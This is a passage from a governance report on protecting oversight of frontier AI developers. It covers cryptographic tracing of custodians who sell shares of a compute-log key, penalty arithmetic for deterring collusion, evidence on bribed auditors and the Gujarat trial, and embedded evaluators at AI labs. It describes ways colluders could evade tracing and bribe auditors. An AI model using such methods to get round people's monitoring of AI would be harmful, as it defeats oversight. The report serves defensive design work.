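New keys and new custodians limit the harm after a leak, but they give custodians no reason to refuse a bribe. In 2021, the cryptographers Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan imagined a buyer who advertises for shares of somebody's secret. The buyer promises each custodian a large payment, and also immunity, because the collection method leaves no evidence that could prove in court who supplied a share.

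With Shamir's scheme, the buyer can keep that promise. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that in common schemes, any group of custodians large enough to decrypt can also calculate everyone else's share. If the cloud provider, the audit firm and the university pool their shares of the key to the hypothetical compute log, they can calculate that the regulator's share is 0 and the non-profit's is 11, and sell those. So a genuine share in the buyer's hands does not show who sold it.

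### Tracing a box of shares

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan proposed *traceable secret sharing*, which lets an investigator identify people who sold their shares from what they sold. Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* describes the more practical version that Boneh, Partap and Rotem introduced in 2024. In this version, the sellers hand over a program called a *reconstruction box*, which hides their shares inside and outputs the key when given enough further shares.

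Suppose the cloud provider and the audit firm sell such a box. Their shares are 8 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 2, with arithmetic modulo 17. The buyer needs one more share, but an insider passes the box to an investigator, the *tracer*, who can test it without reading its code.

1. The tracer invents a share at a position that belongs to nobody, with height 0 at x = 6. The box combines it with the two hidden shares and returns 7.

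2. The tracer changes the height to 1, and the box returns 2.

3. Raising the height by 1 changed the answer by 2 − 7 = −5, which is 12 modulo 17. So the box multiplies the third share by 12. This multiplier depends only on the three positions. For hidden shares at 1 and 2, it is (1 × 2) / ((1 − 6)(2 − 6)) = 1/10, which is 12 modulo 17. None of the other nine pairs of custodians gives 12.

In the real scheme, the positions are long random numbers, so the tracer repeats the test with other invented positions until it can solve for the hidden ones. To prevent the tracer from framing anyone, the dealer keeps the positions secret and gives it only a list of their one-way transformations, which are similar to hashes. If the tracer produces a number whose transformation matches the audit firm's entry, the number must have come from the box, because the tracer could not have calculated it from the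 list. Cryptographers call this protection against false accusation *non-imputability*.

The 2021 scheme was impractical because the size of each share grew with the square of the secret's length. In the 2024 version, a share is only twice as long as the secret, or 512 bits for a 256-bit key. Hoffmann's own scheme could be extended to custodians whose shares carry different weights.

Both the 2021 and 2024 schemes need a designated tracer with a private tracing key. If the makers of the box had that key, they could program the box to recognise invented shares and refuse to answer. The tracer is therefore another party to vet, and the sellers would want to bribe it. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) removes this role. In its *collaborative* version, a threshold number of custodians trace the box together, and anyone can check the result. If the tracing threshold is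 also three of five, two sellers leave three honest custodians, just enough to trace them. With a threshold of four, three custodians could sell their shares without being able to open the log, and the two honest ones would be too few to trace them.

### Boxes built to escape

The tracer needs at least two answers from the box. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications*, object that sellers could make a box that destroys itself after one answer, which would still suit a buyer who needs the key only once. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, show that boxes that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier work are easy to build, and they offer stronger definitions and new schemes that meet them.

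Baghery and colleagues add a second secret number to each share, which the custodian chooses and the dealer never learns. A custodian can use its share only by proving that it knows both numbers, and the proof identifies the custodian. They argue that nobody would buy half a share, because the system that uses the shares would reject it. Their argument is plausible for a service that checks credentials before granting access, but the scheme does not protect the compute log from a buyer who already has the encrypted files. The buyer can recover the key from the original numbers in three shares and decrypt the files on a private computer.

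Verifiable shares can also help the sellers. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the dealer publishes values that let anyone verify a share, a box can use them to reject the tracer's invented shares. The paper proposes creating dummy shares during the original setup, so that the published values cover them too.

All these schemes assume that the sellers have fewer shares than the threshold. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) explains, in a related setting, that no useful tracing guarantee is possible in general once a group reaches the threshold, because the group can reconstruct the secret and leak it. For example, three custodians could open the March logs and send the text to a competitor, which would leave the tracer with no box to test.

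### Tracing custodians who can already decrypt

If three custodians make and sell a *decoder*, a program that decrypts logs, it can still be traced to at least one of them. Boneh and colleagues developed a method for this called *threshold traitor tracing*, which uses only the decoder's answers.

*Lattice-based Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2026) describes a way to trace custodians who sell a decoder built from their keys. Each custodian receives a series of key pieces, and each piece comes in several versions. An encrypted message has a part for every version of one piece, and a custodian can decrypt it using only the part that matches its own version. The tracer replaces the parts with random data one at a time, testing the decoder repeatedly after each change. If the decoder's success rate drops sharply, the decoder must have relied on the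 part just replaced, so at least one seller had that version. The tracer repeats this for every piece in the series. The dealer who issued the keys assigned the versions according to a code that identifies a real seller even if the sellers mixed their pieces.

Canard and colleagues want anyone to be able to trace collusion, because a single tracing authority would undermine a system meant to divide trust. Their scheme needs no secret tracing key and should resist quantum computers.

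Sellers can avoid giving the buyer a decoder by running an anonymous decryption service instead. Boneh and colleagues accept that such a service would defeat their tracing, because its operators could shut it down at the first suspicious request. They think that buyers may dislike the service because the operators see the decrypted text first and could exploit it. That is a good argument about financial trades, where a few seconds' advance knowledge is worth money, but it is weaker for a compute log. A university running the service could not do much with a developer's research strategy, so a competing developer, who could, would be content to buy the text.

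### Secret sharing with snitching

In 2024, Dziembowski, Faust, Lizurej and Mielniczuk proposed *secret sharing with snitching*, which is meant to work even if enough custodians collude to reconstruct the secret. According to Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025), any unauthorized reconstruction produces proof that some party took part, as long as no large group of custodians trust one another. A colluder can send this proof to a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds deposits and pays them out under fixed rules. The contract then fines the guilty custodian.

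Colluders would try to reconstruct the key without producing any such proof. They could use computation on shares, entering their shares in disguised form so that only the key came out and none of them had evidence against the others. The scheme assumes that some calculations are easy for one machine but impractical to distribute among machines whose owners distrust each other. Hashing is a likely candidate, because an ordinary processor can compute millions of hashes per second, while a joint computation has to break each one into many thousands of small steps on disguised data. If reconstruction takes a huge number of hashes, someone has to run them on a single machine with the inputs visible, and those inputs can incriminate the other colluders.

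The assumption depends on joint computation being slow, so it could weaken as methods improve. It also fails if all the colluders trust the same machine, because its owner can reconstruct the key and delete the evidence. Colluders with a common owner could easily agree on such a machine. A government that compelled three custodians to comply could use its own machine and would have no reason to fine them.

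A sealed processor is a greater danger, because colluders who distrust each other might all trust the chip. They could inspect its program before submitting their shares, to confirm that it reconstructs the key, decrypts the March logs and erases everything else. The hashing would not be much of an obstacle, because a sealed processor is only moderately slower than an ordinary one.

Bormet and colleagues strengthened the scheme in 2025 to cover colluders who can use a trusted third party, such as a smart contract. A sealed processor is usually faster and more private than a smart contract, so custodians considering the stronger scheme should check whether its security proof covers that kind of third party. *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* (Chiang, David and colleagues, 2024) also addresses custodians who use joint computation to decrypt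 undetected, by tying decryption to a proof that incriminates whoever did it.

### Paying custodians to betray each other

Another option is to leave collusion possible but make betrayal more profitable. A 2025 secret-sharing scheme by Gong and colleagues does this by rewarding custodians who betray a collusion. It works only if some custodians are *rational*, meaning they do whatever pays them most. It offers no protection if every custodian is either loyal to the buyer or afraid of the buyer.

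*Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) sets out the arithmetic for a similar scheme, in which a group jointly creates a secret random number for use in, for example, a lottery. Anyone who learns the number early could cheat. Suppose nine participants each hold one share and deposit one coin, and any seven shares reveal the number. A participant who obtains the number early and informs on the group receives all nine coins. The design limits a cheat's lottery winnings to three coins, so informing pays at least three times as much as cheating. The limit is three because three participants can block the final reveal at a cost of three coins.

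Participants who did not collude lose their deposits too. *Economically Viable Randomness* calls this collective punishment inevitable, because nobody can tell which participants pooled their shares. A non-profit would be unwise to risk a deposit on the conduct of four custodians it does not control.

The reward could also encourage fake collusion. With five custodians and a threshold of three, three of them could assemble the key, let one inform, and split the deposits of the two innocent custodians. They would have to trust the informant to share, since *Economically Viable Randomness* assumes that no private contract can force an informant to give up the reward. A smaller reward is a better safeguard, because the three conspirators lose money overall if the informant gets less than three deposits and the scheme destroys the rest.

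The scheme also assumes that a thief must reconstruct the secret on their own machine, which creates the temptation to inform. This assumption fails for threshold decryption because the key is never assembled. The rules for the compute log would therefore also have to reward evidence of an unauthorised decryption.

Colluders can counter these rewards with their own money. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) considers blockchain validators who plan to sign two conflicting histories, an offence for which the network confiscates, or *slashes*, their deposits. Even if the network pays for reports, the validators can stay coordinated if each puts up enough collateral, which anyone who betrays the others would lose. The reward therefore has to exceed what colluders can credibly take from a traitor. A wealthy buyer, such as a foreign intelligence service, may be able to outbid it.

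### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a custodian would gain g from collusion if nobody found out, and would lose L if somebody did. If the probability of detection is d, its expected profit is (1 − d)g − dL. Collusion does not pay if

dL > (1 − d)g, or L > g(1 − d)/d.

If a custodian is offered a $10 million bribe and the probability of detection is 0.2, the expected gain is 0.8 × $10 million = $8 million. To deter collusion, the penalty must exceed $8 million / 0.2 = $40 million. If the custodian can keep the bribe after being caught, the penalty must exceed $10 million / 0.2 = $50 million.

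| Probability of detection | Penalty needed for a $10 million gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10 million |
| 0.2 | $40 million |
| 0.1 | $90 million |
| 0.05 | $190 million |
| 0.01 | $990 million |

The last rows are the ones that apply to secret reading, which may be discovered only through a leaked document, a talkative employee or a competitor's suspicious behaviour.

Few of the five custodians could post $40 million. A large cloud provider could, though it might also expect to gain more than $10 million. The audit firm might manage it, but at 5% interest the locked money would cost it $2 million a year. It would probably pass this on to the developer in its fees, which would make it more dependent on the developer. A university or a small non-profit is unlikely to have the money. A fine on a regulator mostly moves public money from one account to another. The developer could fund the deposits,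 but then a disloyal custodian would lose the developer's money instead of its own. Insurance wouldn't help either, because insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and a policy that did cover it would remove the deterrent.

Losing a cash deposit is only one possible penalty. A custodian's staff could go to prison, a firm could lose its licence, and both could lose future income. These penalties may deter a person who could never post a $4 million deposit against a $1 million bribe. Imposing them requires an enforceable contract or law in the right country and evidence that a court will accept.

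The buyer can also divide the money unevenly, paying more to the custodian with the most to lose, so the condition must hold for the coalition as a whole. If three colluders would share $30 million and would all be caught together with probability 0.2, their combined penalties must exceed $120 million. The three smallest deposits must therefore total more than $120 million. A $200 million deposit from the cloud provider adds no protection if the audit firm, the university and the non-profit have posted $1 million each.

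In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) add the problem of a leaked key that keeps working. They assume every leak brings a one-time penalty, and find that the penalty deters a coalition only if it covers the largest discounted value a single leak can reach. If each future month's log is worth $1 million to a buyer who discounts future value by 1% a month, a key that works indefinitely is worth $100 million. If the custodians generate a new key every three months, a leaked key is worth at most about $3 million.

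With a 0.2 chance of detection, the coalition's combined penalties would have to exceed $400 million to deter a sale of the permanent key, but only about $12 million for the three-month key. Changing keys costs much less than securing the extra $388 million in penalties. The group's membership should change too, so that the same three custodians cannot sell every new key.

### Immunity for the first to confess

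Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, whose members secretly agree to keep prices high. Many authorities offer *leniency*, which usually means full immunity for the first member to confess and smaller reductions in penalties for later ones. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first.

An arrangement for custodians could copy this rule. Suppose outsiders have a 0.2 chance of discovering a sale, and each of the three sellers has an independent 0.1 chance of confessing. Outsiders or either partner could expose a seller who stays silent, so the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.352. The penalty needed to deter a $10 million gain falls from $40 million to about $18.4 million. The probability of confession is invented, but the calculation shows how even unreliable informers can reduce the need for a large deposit.

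Evidence from cartels gives this some support. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) found that, over two decades of US cases, cartel discoveries rose after the government introduced a more generous leniency programme in 1993, then fell below their earlier level. This fits a programme that first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, although nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni et al., 2012), a laboratory experiment, found that leniency deterred cartels but made the surviving ones more stable, while rewards for informers brought prices down to the competitive level.

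Immunity for confessing is less useful against custodians than against cartels. A cartel has to coordinate prices for years, which creates evidence and quarrels, whereas three custodians could sell a key in one afternoon and never speak again. A confession can also end a cartel's overcharging, but it can't undo the leak once a competitor has learned a research plan. Immunity is therefore most useful while the buyer is still recruiting custodians, before they hand over the key.

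*Earn While You Reveal* (2023) describes a "traitor's contract" for a client who pays two servers to do the same calculation and suspects that they may agree on a false answer. One server can report the plot, pretend to go along with it and give the client the correct result before a deadline. That server then gets its deposit back and a further payment. A custodian that is offered a bribe would need the same protection while it kept talking to the buyer on an investigator's behalf. The promise of protection should be public, because it also deters custodians from colluding if they merely fear that a partner has accepted it.

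### Tools in use and tools on paper

Leniency is established practice in competition law, and several blockchains confiscate the deposits of validators who sign conflicting records. Traceable secret sharing, threshold traitor tracing and snitching are published designs, some with prototypes, but none is known to have been used to guard real keys. Luong and colleagues timed their prototype on ordinary hardware with 32 to 256 participants. Tracing a box took between 0.23 and 78 seconds, so speed is not the main obstacle for five custodians. However, their test assumed that the box always works correctly, and a criminal would have no reason to supply a box that reliable.

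Deposits suit the witnesses of a transparency log better than the holders of key shares. A witness that signs two conflicting tree heads leaves two signatures that anyone can compare, so publishing every signed tree head could bring the probability of detection close to 1. If that probability is 0.95, a deposit of only about $530,000 is enough to deter a witness from colluding for a $10 million gain. The deposit should stay locked for as long as a conflicting signature might surface, because it can't be confiscated once the witness has withdrawn it.

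Some measures against collusion among keyholders need no new cryptography. The custody agreement can require frequent key changes, hold staff personally liable, and offer immunity and a reward to the first custodian to report an approach from a buyer. If the developer adds a tracing scheme later, it should use the scheme for new logs, because sellers can still share the old keys without leaving a trace.

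## Appointing, paying and checking auditors

In the hypothetical compute log, the audit firm can falsely certify a record without anyone else's help. Deposits and tracing schemes for key holders do little to prevent this, because an auditor can lie in its report without leaking anything. Preventing it depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays it and who repeats its work.

### Room for a bribe

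In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of collusion between an inspector and the inspected. The working paper behind it, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), has three parties: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who collects it and an agent whom the supervisor watches. In an AI audit, these would be the regulator, the auditor and the developer. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer samples the parts and reports to the employer, who sees only that they arrived.

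If the employer can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, it can pay the engineer a fixed wage whatever the report says, and the engineer has no reason to lie. If payments can be hidden, a worker who would lose money over a bad report can pay the engineer part of that sum to report fewer faults. In this extreme case, the employer cannot get the information at any price, so it should not hire an engineer. The engineer becomes useful again if the employer can later observe something that depends on the true quality and tie the engineer's pay to it.

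A side payment is therefore possible whenever the developer's gain from a false report exceeds the auditor's expected loss. Suppose a clean report on the March logs is worth $500 million to the developer. The auditor would lose $50 million in fines and future fees if someone exposed the lie, and the chance of exposure is 20%. The auditor's expected loss is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million. Any bribe above $10 million leaves the auditor better off, and the developer could offer many times that amount. If the auditor also had to give up the bribe when caught, the minimum bribe would rise only to $12.5 million.

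A heavier penalty for the auditor is unlikely to close the gap. At a 20% chance of exposure, it would have to be $2.5 billion to match the developer's gain, and a small audit firm would go bankrupt long before paying it. Better detection does more, because exposure may also destroy what the developer bought. If it does, and d is the probability of exposure, the two parties' combined expected profit in millions of dollars is

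500(1 − d) − 50d.

This profit is $390 million at d = 0.2 and falls to zero at about d = 0.91. Fining the developer for the bribery itself also reduces it. At d = 0.5, a fine of $450 million removes the profit, but at d = 0.2 the fine would have to be $1.95 billion.

Fines for violations an audit uncovers have the opposite effect. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that raising a manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. If an honest report on the March run would also bring a $200 million fine, a false one would be worth $700 million. A government that increases the penalties for secret training runs should therefore also strengthen its checks on auditors.

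Tirole expected most hidden payments to take some form other than money. A job or a consulting contract could serve as payment. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports a finding from one who accepts payment in advance to stop looking. The second kind of collusion is probably harder to prosecute, because an auditor that never searched the logs has no finding in its files that contradicts its report.

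### When the audited party pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an agency's employee doubted that a bundle deserved the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor, as Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The agencies had government certification, but they would have lost market share immediately if they had turned business away, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival.

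Two studies cited by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* suggest that the prospect of future contracts can bias ratings without a bribe. In one rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the difference between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades. The other study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged the companies and an agency that charged investors. The ratings diverged more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

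Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, and also earned millions in consulting fees from it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Andersen's clients then left and the firm collapsed. This is about as large a penalty as a firm can suffer, but the risk of it had not deterred the people responsible. One likely reason is that the partners who serve a lucrative client benefit directly from keeping it, while the whole firm bears the loss if things go wrong.

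The threat of ruin is probably weaker now. According to Scholl, governments have avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few remain. He mentions a fine of just $745,000 for the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022.

After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms' work. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the largest firms, obtained the board's confidential lists of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect. KPMG had recruited people from the board who brought or passed on such information, and another source still worked at the board and hoped for a job at KPMG. The lists let KPMG staff review and improve the chosen files before the inspectors arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

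Cooling-off periods address the job offers, but the list of chosen files was a separate weakness. If the board had chosen the files with a public random number that appeared only after KPMG had closed them, as in the method for sampling compute logs, nobody could have leaked the list before the files were closed.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to change auditors' behaviour comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Its highly polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often didn't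 take all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to use private auditors. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
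3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these *back-checks*. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

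Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but 59% of the colleges' checks found levels above it. The auditors' readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not suspiciously low.

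| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of passing readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

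The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some clearly remained. Better auditors do not explain the drop, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading under the new ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants faced the most serious consequences from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just over it. A few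 extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Around 30% of the plants in each group still submitted no audit in a given year, and even an honest auditor cannot report on a plant that keeps it out. The results suggest that the plants without audits included especially dirty ones in the group under the old rules.

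### One package, four changes

The experiment tested all the new rules together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on two of them, from comparisons that were not randomised. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to plants under the old rules, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at such plants.

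They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite back-checks. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing more work, or return some of it to the plant. If the fee is too low to pay for measurements, a randomly assigned auditor won't take them either. A developer or regulator that adopts only central payment therefore cannot expect Gujarat's 80% reduction.

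The package is also harder to apply to frontier AI, partly because so few firms are involved. Gujarat had 473 plants in the trial and 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas a handful of companies develop frontier models and few outside firms can assess them. If each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor that falsifies 15 reports has a 96% chance of having at least one checked, but an auditor that has only two clients and falsifies both reports has a 36% chance. Choosing randomly among three qualified firms also gives little protection against a developer that has cultivated all three.

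AI evidence is also rarely as easy to recheck as a reading from a chimney, though some of it comes close. A second firm can re-add the chip-hours in a hashed log, or rescore stored test transcripts, and should get the same answer. But two honest assessors may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, so a dishonest assessor can present a false judgement as an honest disagreement. Back-checks would therefore work best if auditors reported repeatable findings separately from their judgements.

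A Gujarat audit was worth less than $1,000 to the auditor, and the plants in the trial were small or medium-sized. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a rule that withstands their bribes would withstand an offer of $10 million. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Changing auditors by rule

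Courts don't enforce secret deals, so each side has to trust the other. Tirole argues that long relationships make such deals easier to sustain, which is the main theoretical argument for requiring companies to change auditors regularly. The United States considered this requirement after Enron, with support from three former heads of its securities regulator, but did not adopt it.

The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. In Spain, which for some years required rotation by law, Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009) found no evidence that the law made auditors of financially troubled companies more willing to warn that a company might fail. In Italy, where rotation was compulsory for listed companies, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of firm. Evidence from China is more favourable.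 Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied the rotation of individual partners within a firm and found that auditors required more corrections to accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. This suggests that partners work more carefully when they know a successor will soon see their files, or when they are seeing a predecessor's files for the first time.

Gujarat's old system also had a rotation rule that barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Its auditors falsified reports anyway. Each new auditor depended on the plant's goodwill just as the last one had, so it had the same incentive.

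Rotating audit firms would slow audits of frontier AI, because each new team has to learn a developer's systems before it can find anything. With only three qualified firms, a developer would also soon return to the first one. Rotating the lead assessors within the same firm would preserve some knowledge of the developer's systems, and an overlap between the outgoing and incoming leads would let one check the other.

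### Choosing the appointment rules

Appointing auditors by lottery stops the developer from shopping for a lenient one and prevents officials from giving the job to friends. But a lottery may pick a firm that lacks the right skills or has a financial tie to the developer, so someone has to vet the list first. A regulator can choose a firm that suits the job, but this gives others a reason to try to influence the regulator. The two methods can be combined by having a regulator approve the list and using a public random number to select a firm from it.

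*Who pays.* Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would both select and pay assessors. Developers might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10–50 million from each leading company, similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The plan includes rotation, a "four-eyes" rule that no one can approve an assessment alone, and a protected channel for assessors to report interference.

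Pooling removes the direct payment, which is the most obvious reason to please a developer. It also gives assessors a steadier income than the philanthropy many of them depend on. If the fund has only a few large contributors, the people running it could still be reluctant to offend one of them, especially if contributions are voluntary. A compulsory levy would be safer than a subscription, and the developers should not appoint the non-profit's board. Pooling does not remove the conflict of interest created by equity that an assessor acquired in a previous job at the developer, or by a promised future job.

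Paying the auditor a fixed fee prevents a developer from paying more for a better result. The fee has to cover the full cost of the work, and somebody has to check that the work was done, because an auditor on a fixed fee earns more by doing less. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to charge for their work upfront. This weakens the link between the fee and the grade, but an agency still has a reason to give a good grade if it wants the next contract.

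In the $500 million case, countering bribes with a bonus for reporting problems could cost more than the audit is worth. As Kofman and Lawarree (1996) point out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to pay both for refusing a bribe. Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest secretly varying the inspector's incentives so that the briber does not know how much to offer, and they find that this sometimes helps. It would help little here, because a developer with $500 million at stake can offer more than any plausible bonus.

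A cooling-off period, which bars an assessor from working for a developer for, say, two years after auditing it, makes a job offer less valuable as a bribe. It also shrinks a small pool of experts, some of whom may refuse to become auditors. The ban would do less damage if it were shorter for junior staff and longer for anyone who signs reports or knows which records an inspector will check.

*Second auditors.* In the example, bribing two auditors with the same amount at stake costs a little over $20 million instead of $10 million, so the extra bribe would not deter the developer. A second auditor is useful because it may expose the first, so the developer should not know who the second auditor is, or whether there will be one, until the first report is final. The drawbacks are that more people see confidential records and that the second firm may honestly repeat the first one's mistake.

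*Liability.* Making auditors pay for false reports gives them a reason to be careful and gives victims a chance of compensation. But many AI assessors are small, and unlimited liability could drive them out of the market or lead them to hedge their reports so heavily that nobody can rely on them. As with custodians, personal penalties for knowing dishonesty avoid part of this problem. Koivula and Tlaie also want developers to be clearly liable when their systems cause harm, so that developers have a reason to buy rigorous assessments.

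*Protected reporting.* An employee of the auditor or the developer may be the only person who knows about a bribe without being party to it. A hotline costs very little, but employees who use it risk retaliation. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that if an authority intervenes whenever it receives a tip, the wrongdoer can infer from each intervention that someone talked, and threats can then silence everyone. The authority has to make this inference less reliable. For example, it could inspect some developers at random every quarter and investigate tips during those visits, so that an inspector's arrival is not evidence of an informer. The drawback is that some tips have to wait, and some inspections find nothing.

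### The dispute over competing verifiers

Some proposals would still let developers choose their auditors and would rely on competition between those auditors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, wants governments to set safety outcomes and license private *independent verification organisations* to certify developers against them. Developers who opted in would gain partial protection from legal liability. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023, with private regulators that could also impose penalties.

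Scholl objects that developers will choose whichever verifier is fastest and cheapest, so each verifier will do the minimum that its licence requires. He expects a repeat of the credit ratings failure. Buyers of AI may not resist this, because they bear only some of the harm if a system fails. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing their own, but he argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing.

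The proposal tries to deter lax verifiers with the threat of losing their licence, and with it their whole business, if their clients miss the government's safety outcomes. Supporters also expect competing firms to develop better tests than a government agency could. The licence threat fits the exception in Tirole's model, in which the supervisor's reward depends on something the principal can later observe. It should work for failures that are frequent and visible, such as a chatbot leaking customers' data. It is much weaker for a rare catastrophe or a secret training run, where a lax verifier may have a perfect record for years, just as the rating agencies looked reliable while house prices rose.

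Scholl overstates his case when he says that doing anything beyond the minimum is bad business. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's corrupt market, although this was plainly not enough to prevent the corruption. Random assignment need not end competition. In the second year of the trial, auditors could not compete for clients, but they earned more if their readings were more accurate. A licensing body could similarly assign verifiers by lot and give more or better-paid work to those whose findings held up in back-checks, or who found faults that others had missed. Verifiers would then compete to find problems, at least for the kinds of evidence that a second team can check.

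## Judging the auditors of frontier AI developers

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies. These *embedded evaluators* have access to internal systems and unreleased models, whereas earlier assessors mostly tested nearly finished models from outside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

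Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. A reviewer can ask the same seven questions about each arrangement.

- Who chose the assessor?
- Who pays it?
- What may it see?
- Whom may it interview?
- Who holds the raw evidence?
- Who can redact the report?
- Can the assessor say that the developer refused it something?

Who chooses and pays the assessor affects how easily a developer could obtain a false certificate. Limits on the assessor's access to records and interviews make it easier to leave information out, and control over the evidence or the report's text makes it easier to withhold information.

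### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's main assessor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do and what risks they pose. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

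Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. It also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks (the risks that a model will act against its developer's intentions).

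METR can publish its views on the level of risk, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the hidden text. In return, the six team members work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people who could catch the team's mistakes.

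These terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Only evaluators in the top tier have access like an employee's.

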